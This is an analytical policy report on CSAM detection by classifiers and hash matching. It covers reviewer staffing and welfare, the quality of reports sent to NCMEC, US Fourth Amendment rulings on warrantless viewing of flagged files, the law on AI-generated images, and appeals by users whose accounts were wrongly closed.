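A company can review more flags by having one person check each flag and asking for two more votes only when that person sees abuse or isn't sure. Checking all 100,800 flags once takes 840 hours. If the first reviewer refers the 800 abusive files and a tenth of the innocent ones, the extra votes take 180 hours, for a total of 1,020 hours instead of 2,520. But if the first reviewer mistakenly dismisses an abusive file, it is missed for good. Rottier and colleagues recommend a more cautious version, in which two people judge every file and call in a third when they are uncertain. They would keep three blind votes for files that may serve as evidence in a criminal case.

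The clearest measurements of how staffing limits detection come from research on hate speech. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues had people label 540,000 tweets sampled from a single day in 2022 and ran classifiers on them. No threshold gave both high precision and high recall, but the classifiers ranked tweets well, with about half of the hateful ones in the top 3.2% by score.

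The researchers then simulated moderators working down a list of tweets ranked by score and by early likes, replies and shares. With the platform's reported number of moderators, the simulated moderators prevented 24.5% of users' exposure to hateful tweets, averaged over six languages. Preventing 80% of exposure in English would have cost about 1.3% of the company's annual revenue. Tonneau and colleagues conclude that the technology is good enough and that hate speech persists because of how platforms spend their money.

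That conclusion doesn't carry over directly to CSAM. About 0.29% of the tweets were hateful, which is 290 times the prevalence of CSAM on the hypothetical service. The top 3.2% of that service's uploads would be 3.2 million files a day, so a classifier would have to concentrate CSAM in a much smaller share of uploads before any realistic team could use it. Ranking by audience would also be a mistake. An image that one person sends to another gets no likes, but it may be the only evidence that someone is abusing a child now. Organisation E instead puts images of prepubescent children at the front of its queue.

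### When reviewers trust the score

A classifier's score can influence a reviewer just as a colleague's vote can, and it may be more misleading. As the earlier example showed, a file that scores 0.98 on an ordinary service can still be almost certainly innocent. A moderator who reads 0.98 as "98% sure" will start from the wrong assumption and may see abuse in an ambiguous family photo.

Reviewers can also learn to distrust the flags. When only 0.8% of them are correct, a moderator who dismisses every file without looking will be right 99.2% of the time. (Kappa would expose this, because a reviewer who always gives the same answer agrees with a careful colleague only as often as chance predicts.)

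The Dutch experiment tested colleagues' votes rather than classifier scores, so it doesn't show how strong either effect is with a classifier. The simplest precaution is to use the score to order the queue but hide it until the reviewer has voted. Even then, reviewers will notice that the worst files come first, so the service should shuffle the files within each batch. The service can measure how much reviewers defer to the score by attaching false scores to test files with known answers. Of the 14 experts interviewed, six wanted AI only to prioritise cases and never to vote, while five others thought it could support the first or second review.

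### What the work does to reviewers

Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *I've Seen Enough*, surveyed 166 content moderators who worked for contractors in countries such as India and the Philippines, and a smaller group in the US. In both samples, about 26% scored above the clinical cut-off for probable post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), and 42% to 49% scored above the cut-off for depression. Clinicians also interviewed the American group and rated the moderators' PTSD symptoms 1.5 standard deviations more severe than those of data labellers and technical support staff, which is a very large difference. However, the American sample had only 45 people in total, and moderators who were struggling may have been keener to take part.

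Moderators who rated their workplace culture as poor tended to be more depressed, and those who coped by avoidance had more symptoms of both conditions. Gauthier and colleagues conclude that the amount of distressing material people see doesn't explain the risk by itself. But *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* reports a survey in which moderators who saw distressing content every day had more psychological distress and secondary trauma than the rest. Those who saw it weekly or monthly were hardly different from those who saw it less often. If daily exposure causes the harm, rotating staff so that nobody does this work every day might help even if total exposure stays the same. The survey can't prove that, and only about a third of its respondents had seen CSAM at all.

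More accurate classifiers make this problem worse in one respect. With three votes per file, the hypothetical service's reviewers look at abuse 2,400 times a day whichever classifier it uses. That is fewer than six times each for a team of 420, but 300 times each for a team of eight. If a company buys a better classifier and cuts its review team to match, the remaining staff will look at almost nothing but abuse. Requiring two votes instead of three would cut the viewings by a third, and the experts gave this as a reason for organisation E's change.

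Software can also show reviewers less of each image. *But Who Protects the Moderators?* (2018) examined how little of an image a person needs to see to judge it correctly. *HateBuffer* (2025) summarises later experiments in which greyscale or blurred images improved moderators' emotional responses without reducing their accuracy. In one version, moderators could uncover parts of the image when they needed to.

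These results may not hold for CSAM. The Dutch reviewers judged age partly from skin and teeth, details that blurring removes. Reviewers could still use a blurred first look to dismiss an obvious mistake or recognise a picture from a known series, and open the full image for the rest. Software that groups near-identical pictures also helps, since a reviewer can judge a whole set by looking at one picture.

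### Reports that waste investigators' time

A platform that skips review leaves it to NCMEC and the police. In the extreme case, Amazon filed 1,098,047 reports in 2025 about files it had found while scanning AI training data. Its staff reviewed them afterwards, confirmed 4,376 files as CSAM, and retracted the other 1,093,671 reports (99.60%) as false positives. The retracted reports made up about 5% of everything the CyberTipline received that year. Amazon had scanned billions of files, so it wrongly flagged at most about one in 1,800, yet almost every report was wrong. Checking each file for 30 seconds before reporting it would have taken about 9,150 hours, or five people working for a year.

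Correct reports can waste time too. *Challenges in the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Grossman, Pfefferkorn and Shah, 2024) draws on interviews for the Stanford Internet Observatory to describe an imaginary detective's morning. The detective spends half an hour on a horrific video before realising that an earlier report about the same uploader has already gone to the local police. The detective spends another 15 minutes closing three reports about one well-known meme that people share as a bad joke, although it is legally CSAM. The detective then gets a warrant to open a file that nobody at the platform had viewed, and finds the same meme. The times are illustrative, but interviewees described all of these problems.

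Platforms could make their reports easier for police to sort and use by filling in more of NCMEC's form. If they tick "Potential Meme", NCMEC classifies the report as informational and American police can easily set it aside. According to the Stanford Internet Observatory, a report is most useful to police when it includes the upload's IP address and time, any information about the victim, and the file itself, since a hash alone isn't enough. Many reports lack these because executives don't want to spend engineers' time on the reporting software, or because the staff who knew how to work on it have left.

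Fallon McNulty of NCMEC testified in a New Mexico trial that about two thirds of the country's Internet Crimes Against Children units had at one time declined to accept Meta's tips (Hughes, 2026, *New Mexico jury hears about child sexual exploitation on Meta Platforms*). Some tips repeated the same memes, and others named people whose accounts had been hacked. McNulty added that Meta's reports had improved over the last two years or so. Meta's head of child safety policy blamed the federal reporting law for the excess reports (Hughes and Dinzeo, 2026, *Meta defends CSAM reporting practices in New Mexico trial*). That explanation has some merit, because the law fines companies for knowingly failing to report but leaves most of a report's content up to them, so sending everything is the safe choice.

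But the law doesn't explain why the quality of reports varies so much. The share of the dating app Grindr's reports that included a location fell from 35% in 2024 to 4% in 2025, according to The Washington Times (2026). After Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to eight companies about such problems, NCMEC said that all eight had significantly improved their reporting, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley's Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*. This suggests that the companies could have improved their reports earlier.

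Investigators also have to judge whether images are AI-generated, because mainstream platforms don't systematically check this for the CSAM they report, according to Stanford's *New Report on AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, which draws on 52 interviews. An investigator who mistakes a generated image for a photograph may spend days looking for a child who doesn't exist, but dismissing a real photograph as generated may leave a child with an abuser. Because the second mistake is so much worse, investigators have to treat doubtful images as real, so each convincing fake can take as much time as a photograph. Platform staff told the Stanford researchers that they thought such material was still rare on their services, which limits the extra work for now.

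### What a small service can do

A small service has far fewer flags to review. With 100,000 uploads a day and the same prevalence as the hypothetical service, it would receive about one abusive file a day. A classifier with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would add 100 false flags a day, which one person could check in 50 minutes. Lowering the rate to 0.001% would reduce the false flags to one a day.

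A small service usually lacks the software around the classifier. Reviewers need a queue, a record of each decision and a way to send a complete report to NCMEC, and a company with three engineers is unlikely to build all that. ROOST's Coop provides these for free, along with a way to handle appeals, and runs on the service's own computers. It can take flags from hash matching, Google's classifier and OpenAI's. ROOST says Coop is the only free tool that covers both review and reporting.

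Coop doesn't supply reviewers. A service with one trained moderator can't get a second independent vote on a doubtful picture, and that person sees every abusive file the service finds. The moderator should at least record that they viewed the file and note any doubt about the person's age or whether the image is AI-made, so that NCMEC's analysts know what they still have to decide.

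## What police may open and courts accept after an automated flag

In much of the US, the police need a warrant to open a reported file that nobody at the company has looked at. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bars unreasonable searches by the government, and opening someone's private file normally counts as a search. The amendment doesn't restrict private companies. Under the private-search doctrine, if Google looks through a user's photos on its own initiative and sends one to the police, an officer may look at the same photo without a warrant, as long as the officer goes no further than Google did.

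The doctrine is easy to apply when a Google employee opened the photo, but much harder when only software examined it, because courts then have to decide how much the company's search had already revealed.

### Two cases about parcels

In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), employees of a freight company opened a damaged package, found bags of white powder in a tube and called a federal drug agent, who inspected the contents without a warrant. The Supreme Court allowed this because there was a "virtual certainty" that the agent would find nothing else of significance and learn nothing the employees hadn't already told him.

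*Walter v. United States* (1980) reached the opposite result. A misdirected package contained boxes of film with explicit drawings and descriptions on them. The people who received it read the boxes but didn't watch the films. Federal agents then watched them without a warrant, and the Supreme Court held that the agents had exceeded the recipients' private search.

The dispute about hash matches is largely about which of these cases they resemble. The police may open the file without a warrant if a match is like seeing the powder, but they need one if it is like reading the box.

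### How the federal courts split

| Court | Case | May police view a hash-matched file without a warrant if nobody at the company opened it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth Circuit (includes Texas) | *Reddick*, 2018 | Yes |
| Sixth Circuit (includes Ohio) | *Miller*, 2020 | Yes |
| Eleventh Circuit (includes Florida) | *Brillhart*, 2026 | Yes |
| Ninth Circuit (includes California) | *Wilson*, 2021 | No |
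| Second Circuit (includes New York) | *Maher*, 2024 | No |
| Fourth Circuit (includes Virginia) | *Lowers*, 2026 | No |

The latest of these rulings is the Eleventh Circuit's July 2026 decision in *United States v. Brillhart*, in which Newsom (2026) sets out both sides. Google had reported four files from Richard Brillhart's email accounts. Its employees had viewed three of them. The fourth had the same hash as a file from another user's account that an employee had classified as CSAM. A police officer in Florida opened all four without a warrant, and federal agents used the results to get warrants for Brillhart's home and accounts.

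One of three things the courts disagree about is whether a hash is like the label on a film box. The Second, Fourth and Ninth Circuits compare an unopened file to a sealed container and the hash to its label. The Eleventh Circuit replies that software computes the hash from the same ones and zeros that make up the picture, so the hash "*is* the content". That goes too far, since nobody can reconstruct a picture from a 32-character string. But the label comparison is worse, because anyone can mislabel a film box, while two different files will almost never share a cryptographic hash by accident.

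The Ninth and Eleventh Circuits also disagree about how much the company must have learned about a file before police can open it without a warrant. In *Wilson*, the Ninth Circuit emphasised that by opening the files, the agent learned details of the images that Google's report hadn't described. The Eleventh Circuit considers which files the private party examined, not how closely. In an earlier case, it allowed an agent to study a video more thoroughly than the person who found it had, but not to open a second video that the person had never watched.

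The third disagreement is about whose file somebody viewed. Fourth Amendment rights are personal, so Brillhart couldn't have complained if the police had illegally searched a stranger's account. The Fourth Circuit reasons that the reverse must also hold, so a Google employee who looked at a stranger's copy can't have ended a defendant's privacy in his own. The Eleventh Circuit answers that the match proves the same file was in the defendant's account. The Fourth Circuit's reasoning seems to me the strict courts' best argument, because nobody had opened the defendant's copy, no matter how accurate the hash is.

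Part of the split may reflect what prosecutors proved. In *Lowers*, the record contained no evidence that hash matching was exceedingly reliable, while in *Brillhart* an investigator testified that it was and nobody contradicted her.

Outcomes for defendants can be just as uneven. The Ninth Circuit threw out Wilson's federal conviction, although a California appeals court had upheld the same search a year earlier in a separate state prosecution. In *Maher*, the Second Circuit found that the police had needed a warrant but allowed the evidence under the good-faith exception, which covers officers who reasonably believed that a search was lawful.

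### "Virtual certainty" depends on which hash

The Eleventh Circuit lists error rates that other courts have accepted for hash matching, meaning the chance that two files with the same hash are different. The rates in four cases were 1 in 10,000, less than 1 in a billion, 1 in 50 billion and about 1 in 9 quintillion. The highest is almost a quadrillion times the lowest, which suggests that courts have been repeating numbers without checking what they measure.

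The hash in *Brillhart* seems to have been MD5, a 128-bit cryptographic hash. Two unrelated files share an MD5 hash by accident about once in 2^128 (3 × 10^38) comparisons, so the court had good reason to be confident that the files were identical. The 1 in 50 billion figure, by contrast, is for PhotoDNA, a perceptual hash, and Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel traced it back to a design target. A perceptual match means that the software rates two pictures as similar, and the threshold sets how similar they must be.

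Amazon's reports were all based on hash matches, but Amazon had used an over-inclusive threshold and later retracted 99.60% of the reports. An officer who relied on "hash match" in one of them would almost certainly have been wrong.

Even an exact match is only as good as the original human judgement. If a is the probability that the first reviewer was right and h is the probability that the two files are the same, then the probability that the new file is CSAM is roughly

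a × h

An MD5 match makes it practically certain that two files are identical, but if reviewers are wrong about one file in 100, a flag based on that match is still only 99% reliable. All the error rates the Eleventh Circuit cites concern the matching step. The best public figure for matching and review combined is probably Google's for 2024, when its reviewers confirmed about 99.5% of hash matches.

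### Two Wisconsin cases

Wisconsin's highest court decided two of these cases early in 2026. In *State v. Gasper*, Snapchat's software used PhotoDNA to flag a 16-second video in Michael Gasper's account. According to the state's *Brief in Opposition* (Kaul, Conway and Blimling, 2026), nobody at Snapchat or NCMEC watched it. NCMEC only matched it to visually similar files its staff had viewed before. A state analyst and then a local detective watched it without a warrant, and the detective used it to get a warrant for Gasper's home and devices. Investigators found ten CSAM files on his phone.

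The trial court excluded both the video and the files on the phone. An appeals court reversed that decision, and the state supreme court upheld the reversal on a different ground, holding that PhotoDNA had provided a virtual certainty that the video was CSAM. The police hadn't searched Gasper's phone or Snapchat account without a warrant, Justice Annette Ziegler wrote, but "merely reviewed the full CyberTip", in words that Courthouse News quotes. The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *In eagerly-awaited decision, SCOW holds that police did not exceed scope* (2026) calls the decision narrow. It is still a bigger step than *Brillhart*, because a PhotoDNA match doesn't prove that two files are identical. (The detective testified that he had never received a PhotoDNA report without CSAM attached, which is useful evidence but says little about how rare the errors are.)

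Justice Rebecca Dallet would have reached the same result through the good-faith exception. Justice Susan Crawford thought the court should exclude the video but keep the files from the phone, because the CyberTip alone gave the police probable cause for a warrant. On that view, the detective could have described the match to a judge and gotten a warrant without watching the video.

*State v. Rauch Sharak* was an easier case. Google's systems flagged images in a Google Photos account, and an employee viewed them before Google reported them, according to the Wisconsin Law Journal's *Fourth Amendment-Private Search Doctrine* (2026). An officer then viewed the same files without a warrant. The court found that Google had acted as a private entity and that the sheriff's office hadn't expanded its search, as *Man’s privacy rights not violated after Google flagged child porn* (2026) reports. This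 reasoning applies whether Google's software used a hash or a classifier, because a person had looked at the files.

In April 2026, Gasper asked the US Supreme Court to take his case. Wisconsin waived its right to respond, but the Court requested a response. It then scheduled the petition for its private conference of 28 September, according to the U.S. Supreme Court docket *Michael Joseph Gasper, Petitioner v. Wisconsin* (2026). For Wisconsin, Kaul and colleagues argued that the Court had no jurisdiction because Gasper hadn't been convicted, and that a win wouldn't help him because the files on his phone would remain in evidence.

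The petition also raised the question of whether Snapchat users have any privacy in such files. The Wisconsin appeals court had ruled against Gasper on this question because Snapchat's terms ban CSAM and tell users that the company looks for it. The Eleventh Circuit called the question "close" in *Brillhart* and left it open. Ten days earlier, the Supreme Court had restricted geofencing, in which police ask a company which phones were in a given area at a given time. It ruled 6–3 that the technique violates the Fourth Amendment (Totenberg and Martin, 2026, *Supreme Court restricts use of geofence warrants*). That case did not involve CSAM, but it makes it harder to argue that people give up all protection for their data by leaving it with a company.

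### Why a classifier's score is different

With an exact hash match, a person has already judged one file and software has established that another file is the same, so the judgement applies to both. A classifier's flag doesn't rest on an earlier judgement of the same file. People labelled the images used to train the classifier, but those are different pictures.

This is a problem even under the reasoning of the courts that accept hash matches. The Eleventh Circuit said that Google had used a computer to save one person the trouble of confirming what another had already concluded, but nobody has yet reached a conclusion about a novel image. Google's procedure, as the court describes it, reflects this difference, since an employee reviews a suspicious file by hand if its hash matches nothing in the database.

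The government could still make a respectable argument that a classifier's flag meets the test in *Jacobsen*, which is about certainty and doesn't obviously depend on whether that certainty came from a person or a machine. A classifier also processes the picture itself, unlike the people in *Walter*, who only read the boxes. Newsom expressly leaves open whether a private search must involve a human, because a person had reviewed the earlier copy in Brillhart's case. A sufficiently accurate classifier might therefore pass in the Eleventh Circuit. It seems very unlikely to pass in the Second, Fourth or Ninth, where even a human's judgement about an identical file isn't enough.

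But how accurate is sufficient? Courts haven't put a number on virtual certainty. The hypothetical service from earlier gives an idea of what different numbers would require. One in 100,000 of its uploads is abusive, and its classifier catches 80% of those. If a flag has to be right with probability p, Bayes' rule limits the false-positive rate to about

0.000008 × (1 − p) / p

The last column of the table is an estimate of how a judge might react, not a statement of law.

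| Share of flags that are right (p) | Highest false-positive rate | What a flag alone might support |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 14,000 | Probably neither a warrant nor warrantless opening |
| 33% | 1 in 62,500 | Perhaps a warrant to open the file |
| 50% | 1 in 125,000 | A warrant to open the file |
| 99% | 1 in 12 million | A warrant, and an arguable case for opening without one |
| 99.9% | 1 in 125 million | A stronger case for opening without a warrant |

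LinkedIn's 2021 false-positive rate of about 1 in 180,000 would be low enough for the third row but far too high for the fourth. The 72% that fal reported for the new OpenAI classifier's high-confidence flags is also far from virtual certainty. On present evidence, a classifier's flag can justify applying for a warrant but not searching without one.

### What a judge would need to know

A warrant requires probable cause, which the Supreme Court has described as a "fair probability" that a search will turn up evidence of a crime. The Court refuses to give a percentage, but the probability can be well below certainty. In *Maryland v. Pringle* (2003), police found cocaine in a car with three men, none of whom admitted owning the drugs, and the Court held that the police could arrest any of the three. If exactly one of them owned the drugs, the chance that any given man was the owner was one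 in three.

A classifier is more like a drug-sniffing dog than a freight worker, because the dog signals that a bag contains something no one has seen. In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), the Supreme Court held that a dog's alert can provide probable cause if the dog has performed well in controlled tests. The Court considered such tests a better measure of reliability than the dog's record in the field, where a search may miss drugs that were there.

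Relying on controlled tests of a classifier could be a serious mistake, because its precision depends heavily on how common abusive files are among those it scans. If half the files in a test collection were abusive, 99.9% of the flags from the less accurate classifier in the earlier example would be correct, but on the hypothetical service only 0.8% would be. A judge who saw only the first figure would sign warrants to open 125 innocent files for every abusive one.

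The score itself can mislead in the same way. A useful application would instead give the judge the share of that service's recent flags at that score that reviewers had confirmed. It would also include whether that share differs for family photographs or generated images. Few companies have published any of this, and an officer who receives only "flagged by classifier" can't calculate it.

Other evidence can make up for a weak score. An officer might know that the user has a previous conviction, or that the conversation around the image describes abuse. Several flags on one account also help, but less than they seem to, because similar images can be flagged by the same mistake, as with three innocent pictures of the same toddler in the same bath.

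The harm from a wrong flag also depends on what the warrant allows. Suppose 44% of flags are right and judges issue 100 warrants. Warrants to open a single file would let officers see a picture from each of 56 innocent people, while warrants to search homes would send police to the doors of 56 innocent families. The officer should open the file first and, if it is abusive, return to the judge for a warrant to search the home.

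Applying for warrants takes far longer than having a company moderator view the flagged files. The better classifier in the earlier example produces 1,800 flags a day, which a moderator could view in 15 hours at 30 seconds each. Warrant applications for all of them would take 3,600 hours if each took two hours. Once the moderator has viewed a file and ticked "File Viewed by Company", the police can open that file without a warrant on either side of the split. Sending classifier flags straight to NCMEC therefore saves the company very little time and could create far more work for the police.

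### Why the government can't simply order companies to scan

The private-search doctrine applies only if the search was private. When a company searches as an agent of the government, the Fourth Amendment applies to it as it does to the police. If a photo service became a government agent, every scan of its users' files would be a search without a warrant or any suspicion. Defendants could ask courts to exclude whatever the scans found, so a law meant to catch more offenders could make some of them harder to convict.

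This is one reason the federal reporting law requires companies to report CSAM they know about but says they needn't look for it. Federal appeals courts have repeatedly held that a duty to report doesn't by itself make a company a government agent. A duty to search would be different, because in *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied the Fourth Amendment to drug tests by private railway companies, including some that federal rules authorised and encouraged but didn't require.

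The Court allowed the tests in *Skinner* because their purpose was railway safety, so a scanning law wouldn't automatically be unconstitutional. But in *Ferguson v. City of Charleston* (2001), the Court rejected a public hospital's programme of testing pregnant patients for cocaine and giving the results to the police, because the programme's immediate purpose was to gather evidence for law enforcement. Compulsory scanning for CSAM followed by compulsory reports looks more like *Ferguson*.

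Limits on government searches can also apply to NCMEC, although it is a nonprofit. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), the Tenth Circuit held that NCMEC counts as a governmental entity or agent. AOL's software had matched one of an email's four attachments, but NCMEC opened the email and all four. Then-Judge Neil Gorsuch wrote that this went beyond AOL's search.

NCMEC can publish recommendations, share hashes and give developers controlled access to training data, because companies remain free to use or ignore what it offers. Its legal position would be much weaker if it told a company which classifier to run and at what threshold. If a detective asked a service to run its classifier on a particular suspect's account, the company would most clearly be searching on behalf of the police, and the detective should have a warrant.

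Sorting reports is one of the things classifiers do best, but it also raises an unresolved legal problem. If NCMEC runs a classifier on a file that nobody at the platform has opened, a government agent is arguably examining its contents. Prosecutors could point to another part of *Jacobsen*, where the Court allowed a chemical test of the powder because it showed only whether the powder was cocaine. That reasoning applies less clearly to a classifier score, which depends on everything in the picture and is sometimes wrong.

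### When the child doesn't exist

An image that looks like abuse to the officer who opens it may still be legal to possess, because American law treats images of real children differently from images of invented ones.

The difference goes back to *New York v. Ferber* (1982), in which the Supreme Court allowed states to ban child pornography even when it is not obscene, mainly because making it harms the children shown. In 1996 Congress extended the federal ban to images that only "appear to be" of a minor. The Court struck down that extension in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002) because a wholly computer-generated image records no crime and creates no victim when it is made.

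The government had argued that realistic fakes would let people charged with possessing real images claim that the images were computer-made. The majority wouldn't let the government ban lawful speech to make unlawful speech easier to prosecute. Justice Clarence Thomas agreed with the result, partly because the government couldn't show that anyone had yet escaped conviction that way. But he left room for a different answer if technology changed, as it now has in the way the government feared.

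Congress responded in 2003 with a narrower definition, which covers computer-generated images that are "indistinguishable" from those of a real minor. After *Ashcroft*, it is doubtful whether this definition can apply to a wholly invented child. Congress also passed a separate ban on obscene images of minors, which says that the minor needn't exist. Under *Miller v. California* (1973), an obscene work must, as a whole, appeal to a prurient interest by community standards, show sexual conduct in a patently offensive way and lack serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. Many realistic abuse images would presumably meet this test, but a jury has to decide for each work.

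Obscenity law also has a gap for private possession, because the Court held in *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) that people may keep obscene material in their own homes. In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), it refused to extend that protection to child pornography. The gap affected *United States v. Anderegg*, in which prosecutors accused a Wisconsin man of using the image generator Stable Diffusion to make obscene images of minors and sending some to a 15-year-old. In February 2025 a federal judge cited *Stanley* and dismissed the charge of possessing the images at home, but kept the charges of producing and distributing them and of sending obscene material to a minor. The government appealed the dismissal.

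In England and Wales, whether an image is illegal depends mostly on what it looks like. The Protection of Children Act 1978 covers indecent "pseudo-photographs", meaning images that appear to be photographs, however they were made.

| Image | US federal law | England and Wales |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph of real abuse | Illegal, including to possess at home | Illegal, including to possess at home |
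| Generated image of an identifiable real child in sexual conduct | Within the definition of child pornography; *Ashcroft* left this part of the law alone | Same offences as a photograph if it looks like one |
| Realistic generated image of an invented child | Illegal to make or distribute if obscene; private possession is disputed | Same offences as a photograph |
| Obvious cartoon or drawing | Illegal to make or distribute if obscene; private possession is disputed | Separate offence with a lower maximum sentence, if it meets a stricter test |

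A classifier estimates what an image looks like, so it is better suited to the British question than to the American one, because whether a picture shows a real child depends on how someone made it. An image made from a classmate's school photo and one of an invented girl who happens to look like her could be almost identical. A classifier would give them almost identical scores, and no amount of training would let it determine which one came from the photo, because that information isn't in the pixels.

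A correct "AI-made" tag doesn't settle the matter either, and a wrong one could help a defendant argue in court that the victim might not exist. In the earlier example of such a detector, roughly 85% of the tags were wrongly applied to photographs of real abuse.

Platforms don't have to determine whether an image shows a real child before they report it, because the law requires them to report *apparent* CSAM. Prosecutors who rely on the ban on images of real children must establish this, and they usually need someone who can identify the child. A hash match can sometimes help as well, because a modern image generator can't have made a picture whose hash was already on a list in 2012.

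## Account closures, appeals and the law on scanning for unknown material

When the police open a reported file and find no crime, they close the case. The company that reported the user can still keep the account closed, and US federal law doesn't require it to reconsider.

### The father whose photographs Google flagged

In February 2021, a father in San Francisco, identified in the press only as Mark, photographed an infection in his toddler's genital area for a doctor. Gizmodo recounts that his wife sent the photos through the medical provider's message system, the doctor prescribed antibiotics and the child recovered. But the photos were also backed up to Google's cloud. Two days after Mark took them, Google disabled his account over "harmful content" and reported him to the CyberTipline.

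The photos were new, so they could have matched a hash list only by accident. EFF, a US digital-rights group, blames Google's AI for flagging them and notes that the employees who oversee it also got it wrong.

Mark appealed, and Google turned him down. The police got warrants for his Google data, and he heard about the investigation only ten months later. The police had concluded that "no crime occurred", according to The Independent's *Google accused of sparking 10-month probe into innocent father*. The investigator had tried to reach him earlier, the *New York Times* reported in 2022, but his phone number and email address, which Google had provided, no longer worked.

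Mark then showed Google the police documents, but it still refused to reopen his account. He lost more than a decade of emails, contacts and photos, including those of his son's first years. PhoneArena's *Man cleared by cops after taking medical photo of his kid* reports that a Google spokesperson said the company follows US law in defining CSAM. That makes the refusal harder to defend, because the police knew far more about the photos than any moderator and had found no crime. Police in Houston also cleared another father whom Google had reported over similar photos.

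A flag can also be correct when the user is innocent. 404 Media's *A Developer Accidentally Found CSAM in AI Data* reports that Mark Russo, an app developer, uploaded a widely used AI training dataset to Google Drive without knowing that it contained CSAM. He told a child-safety organisation, which got the dataset taken down, but he couldn't get back into his accounts for months. A more accurate classifier wouldn't have helped him, because Google had identified the material correctly.

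### Mass suspensions in 2025 and 2026

For months in 2025, tens of thousands of people complained that Meta had wrongly banned their Instagram and Facebook accounts, according to the BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police*. More than 500 of them contacted the BBC. Many said Meta had accused them of breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation, and some feared a visit from the police.

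The AI Incident Database includes the case of a Californian paediatric intensive-care nurse who lost her account. Meta told her she had broken its "community standards on child sexual exploitation, abuse and nudity". That heading could cover anything from a video of abuse to a baby in a paddling pool, so she had nothing specific to dispute.

Nobody outside Meta knows how many of the complaints were justified, because people who broke the rules complain too. Meta admitted wrongly removing some Facebook Groups but denied any bigger problem, according to TechRound. However, it restored some accounts only after journalists asked about them, and it suspended other users repeatedly, as CADE's *Instagram users report account suspensions over alleged policy violations* describes. The ordinary appeals process had presumably failed the people who needed a journalist's help, and Meta's published error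 ratio would leave out any of them whose appeal Meta had rejected.

The mass suspensions recorded in 2026 had other causes, so they are not evidence about CSAM classifiers. OECD's *Meta's AI-Driven Account Purge Causes Mass Suspensions and Follower Losses* (2026) says that in May, Meta's checks for underage and fake accounts removed legitimate users, especially in Taiwan. In July, Instagram wrongly deleted dozens of accounts in Iraq after reports that may have been false or malicious, according to OECD's *AI Glitch on Instagram Leads to Mass Account Deletions in Iraq* (2026). Both sources are machine-written entries in the OECD's incident monitor.

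### Why a score is harder to dispute than a match

If a user disputes a hash match, a reviewer with lawful access can compare the upload with the listed image. If the two pictures differ, the match was an accident. If they are the same, the reviewer can ask whoever listed the image to check the decision to list it. The user doesn't need to see either picture.

A classifier flags a photo without matching it to a listed image, and its score doesn't come with a reason. Engineers can cover parts of the photo to see which affect the score most, but finding that bare skin in a bath raised the score doesn't settle whether the photo is abusive.

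The user may have no evidence to offer either. The locked account may hold the only copy of the photo. If there is another copy, keeping it is risky, because possessing it or emailing it to a lawyer could be a crime if the photo is found to be CSAM. But a parent who deletes it may lose the best evidence for the appeal.

A second look at the same picture also helps less than you might expect. Suppose reviewers check 10,000 innocent photos that a classifier has flagged, and misjudge 0.5% of the 9,900 ordinary ones and half of the 100 hard ones, such as medical photos of children.

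| | Ordinary photos | Hard photos | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innocent photos flagged | 9,900 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Wrongly confirmed at first review | about 50 | 50 | about 100 |
| Still wrongly confirmed after an appeal | about 0 | 25 | about 25 |

The first reviewers are wrong about 1% of the photos, but equally skilled reviewers are wrong about 25% of the appeals, because appeals are full of photos that people find hard to judge. Having more people review the same photos is an expensive way to fix this. A doctor's message or a letter from the police, both of which Mark could offer, would help much more.

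### What a fair process would need

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied in full since February 2024, has the most detailed general rules on giving users reasons for decisions and handling their complaints. Here is how those rules compare with what a wrongly flagged user needs.

| | What the user needs | What the DSA requires |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Immediate word of the closure and the accusation | A statement of reasons no later than the start of the restriction |
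| Reasons | Which file, and whether a match, a classifier or another user led to it | The facts relied on, the law or rule broken, and whether software detected the content |
| Human review | A new reviewer who considers evidence from outside the picture | Qualified staff supervise decisions on complaints, and software can't make them alone |
| Time limits | A decision within days | "Timely" handling, with 90 days as the normal limit for an outside dispute body |
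| Restored data | The account, its contents and a correction to the police | Reversal "without undue delay", with no specific rule on returning data |

The DSA wouldn't have solved Mark's problem. Its rules on giving users reasons for decisions cover hosting services generally, but its rules on complaints and outside dispute bodies cover only online platforms, which make users' content public, so they don't apply to a private photo backup. Very small platforms are mostly exempt too. Even on a large platform, users are guaranteed only six months to complain, and Mark didn't learn the result of the police investigation for ten months. The outside dispute bodies also can't make decisions that bind the platform.

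A company's one good reason to be vague is that a detailed notice could warn an offender to destroy evidence, but closing the account already warns him. Telling the user that a classifier flagged a photo as suspected CSAM adds little to that warning, and the police can ask the company to wait if they need time.

When a company restores an account, it should also withdraw the report. Amazon's retraction of more than a million reports shows that companies can do this. While an appeal is pending, the company could return files that nobody disputes, such as emails and contacts, and keep the flagged image locked.

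A quick remedy would also let a service act on weaker evidence. In the earlier table, wrongly closing an account counted as 900 units of harm and waiting counted as 100, so closure made sense only above a probability of 90%. If the service suspended accounts instead, and restored everything within days after a mistake, the harm from an error might fall to 100 units, and the service could then act above 50%.

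### What the laws say about classifiers

| Law | Status in early December 2026 | Classifiers for new material | Accuracy standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU temporary regulation on private messages | Applies until 3 April 2028 | Permitted, except on encrypted messages | As few errors as possible, with human confirmation before a report |
| EU permanent regulation | Under negotiation | Disputed | Not settled |
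| DSA | In force | Permitted, with a ban on general monitoring duties | No minimum, but services must publish accuracy indicators |
| UK Online Safety Act | In force | Permitted, and Ofcom can order their use in some cases | No error rate in the codes, minimum standards for orders |
| US Take It Down Act | In force | Permitted but not required | None |
| US STOP CSAM Act | Bill | Would not require them | None |

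Private messages have the strictest rules. An EU privacy directive protects the confidentiality of communications, so companies need an exemption to scan messages or webmail. The previous exemption expired on 3 April 2026, after the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, failed to agree to extend it. Europol's director expressed grave concern about the effect on investigations the day Parliament's vote made the expiry certain, according to Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations*.

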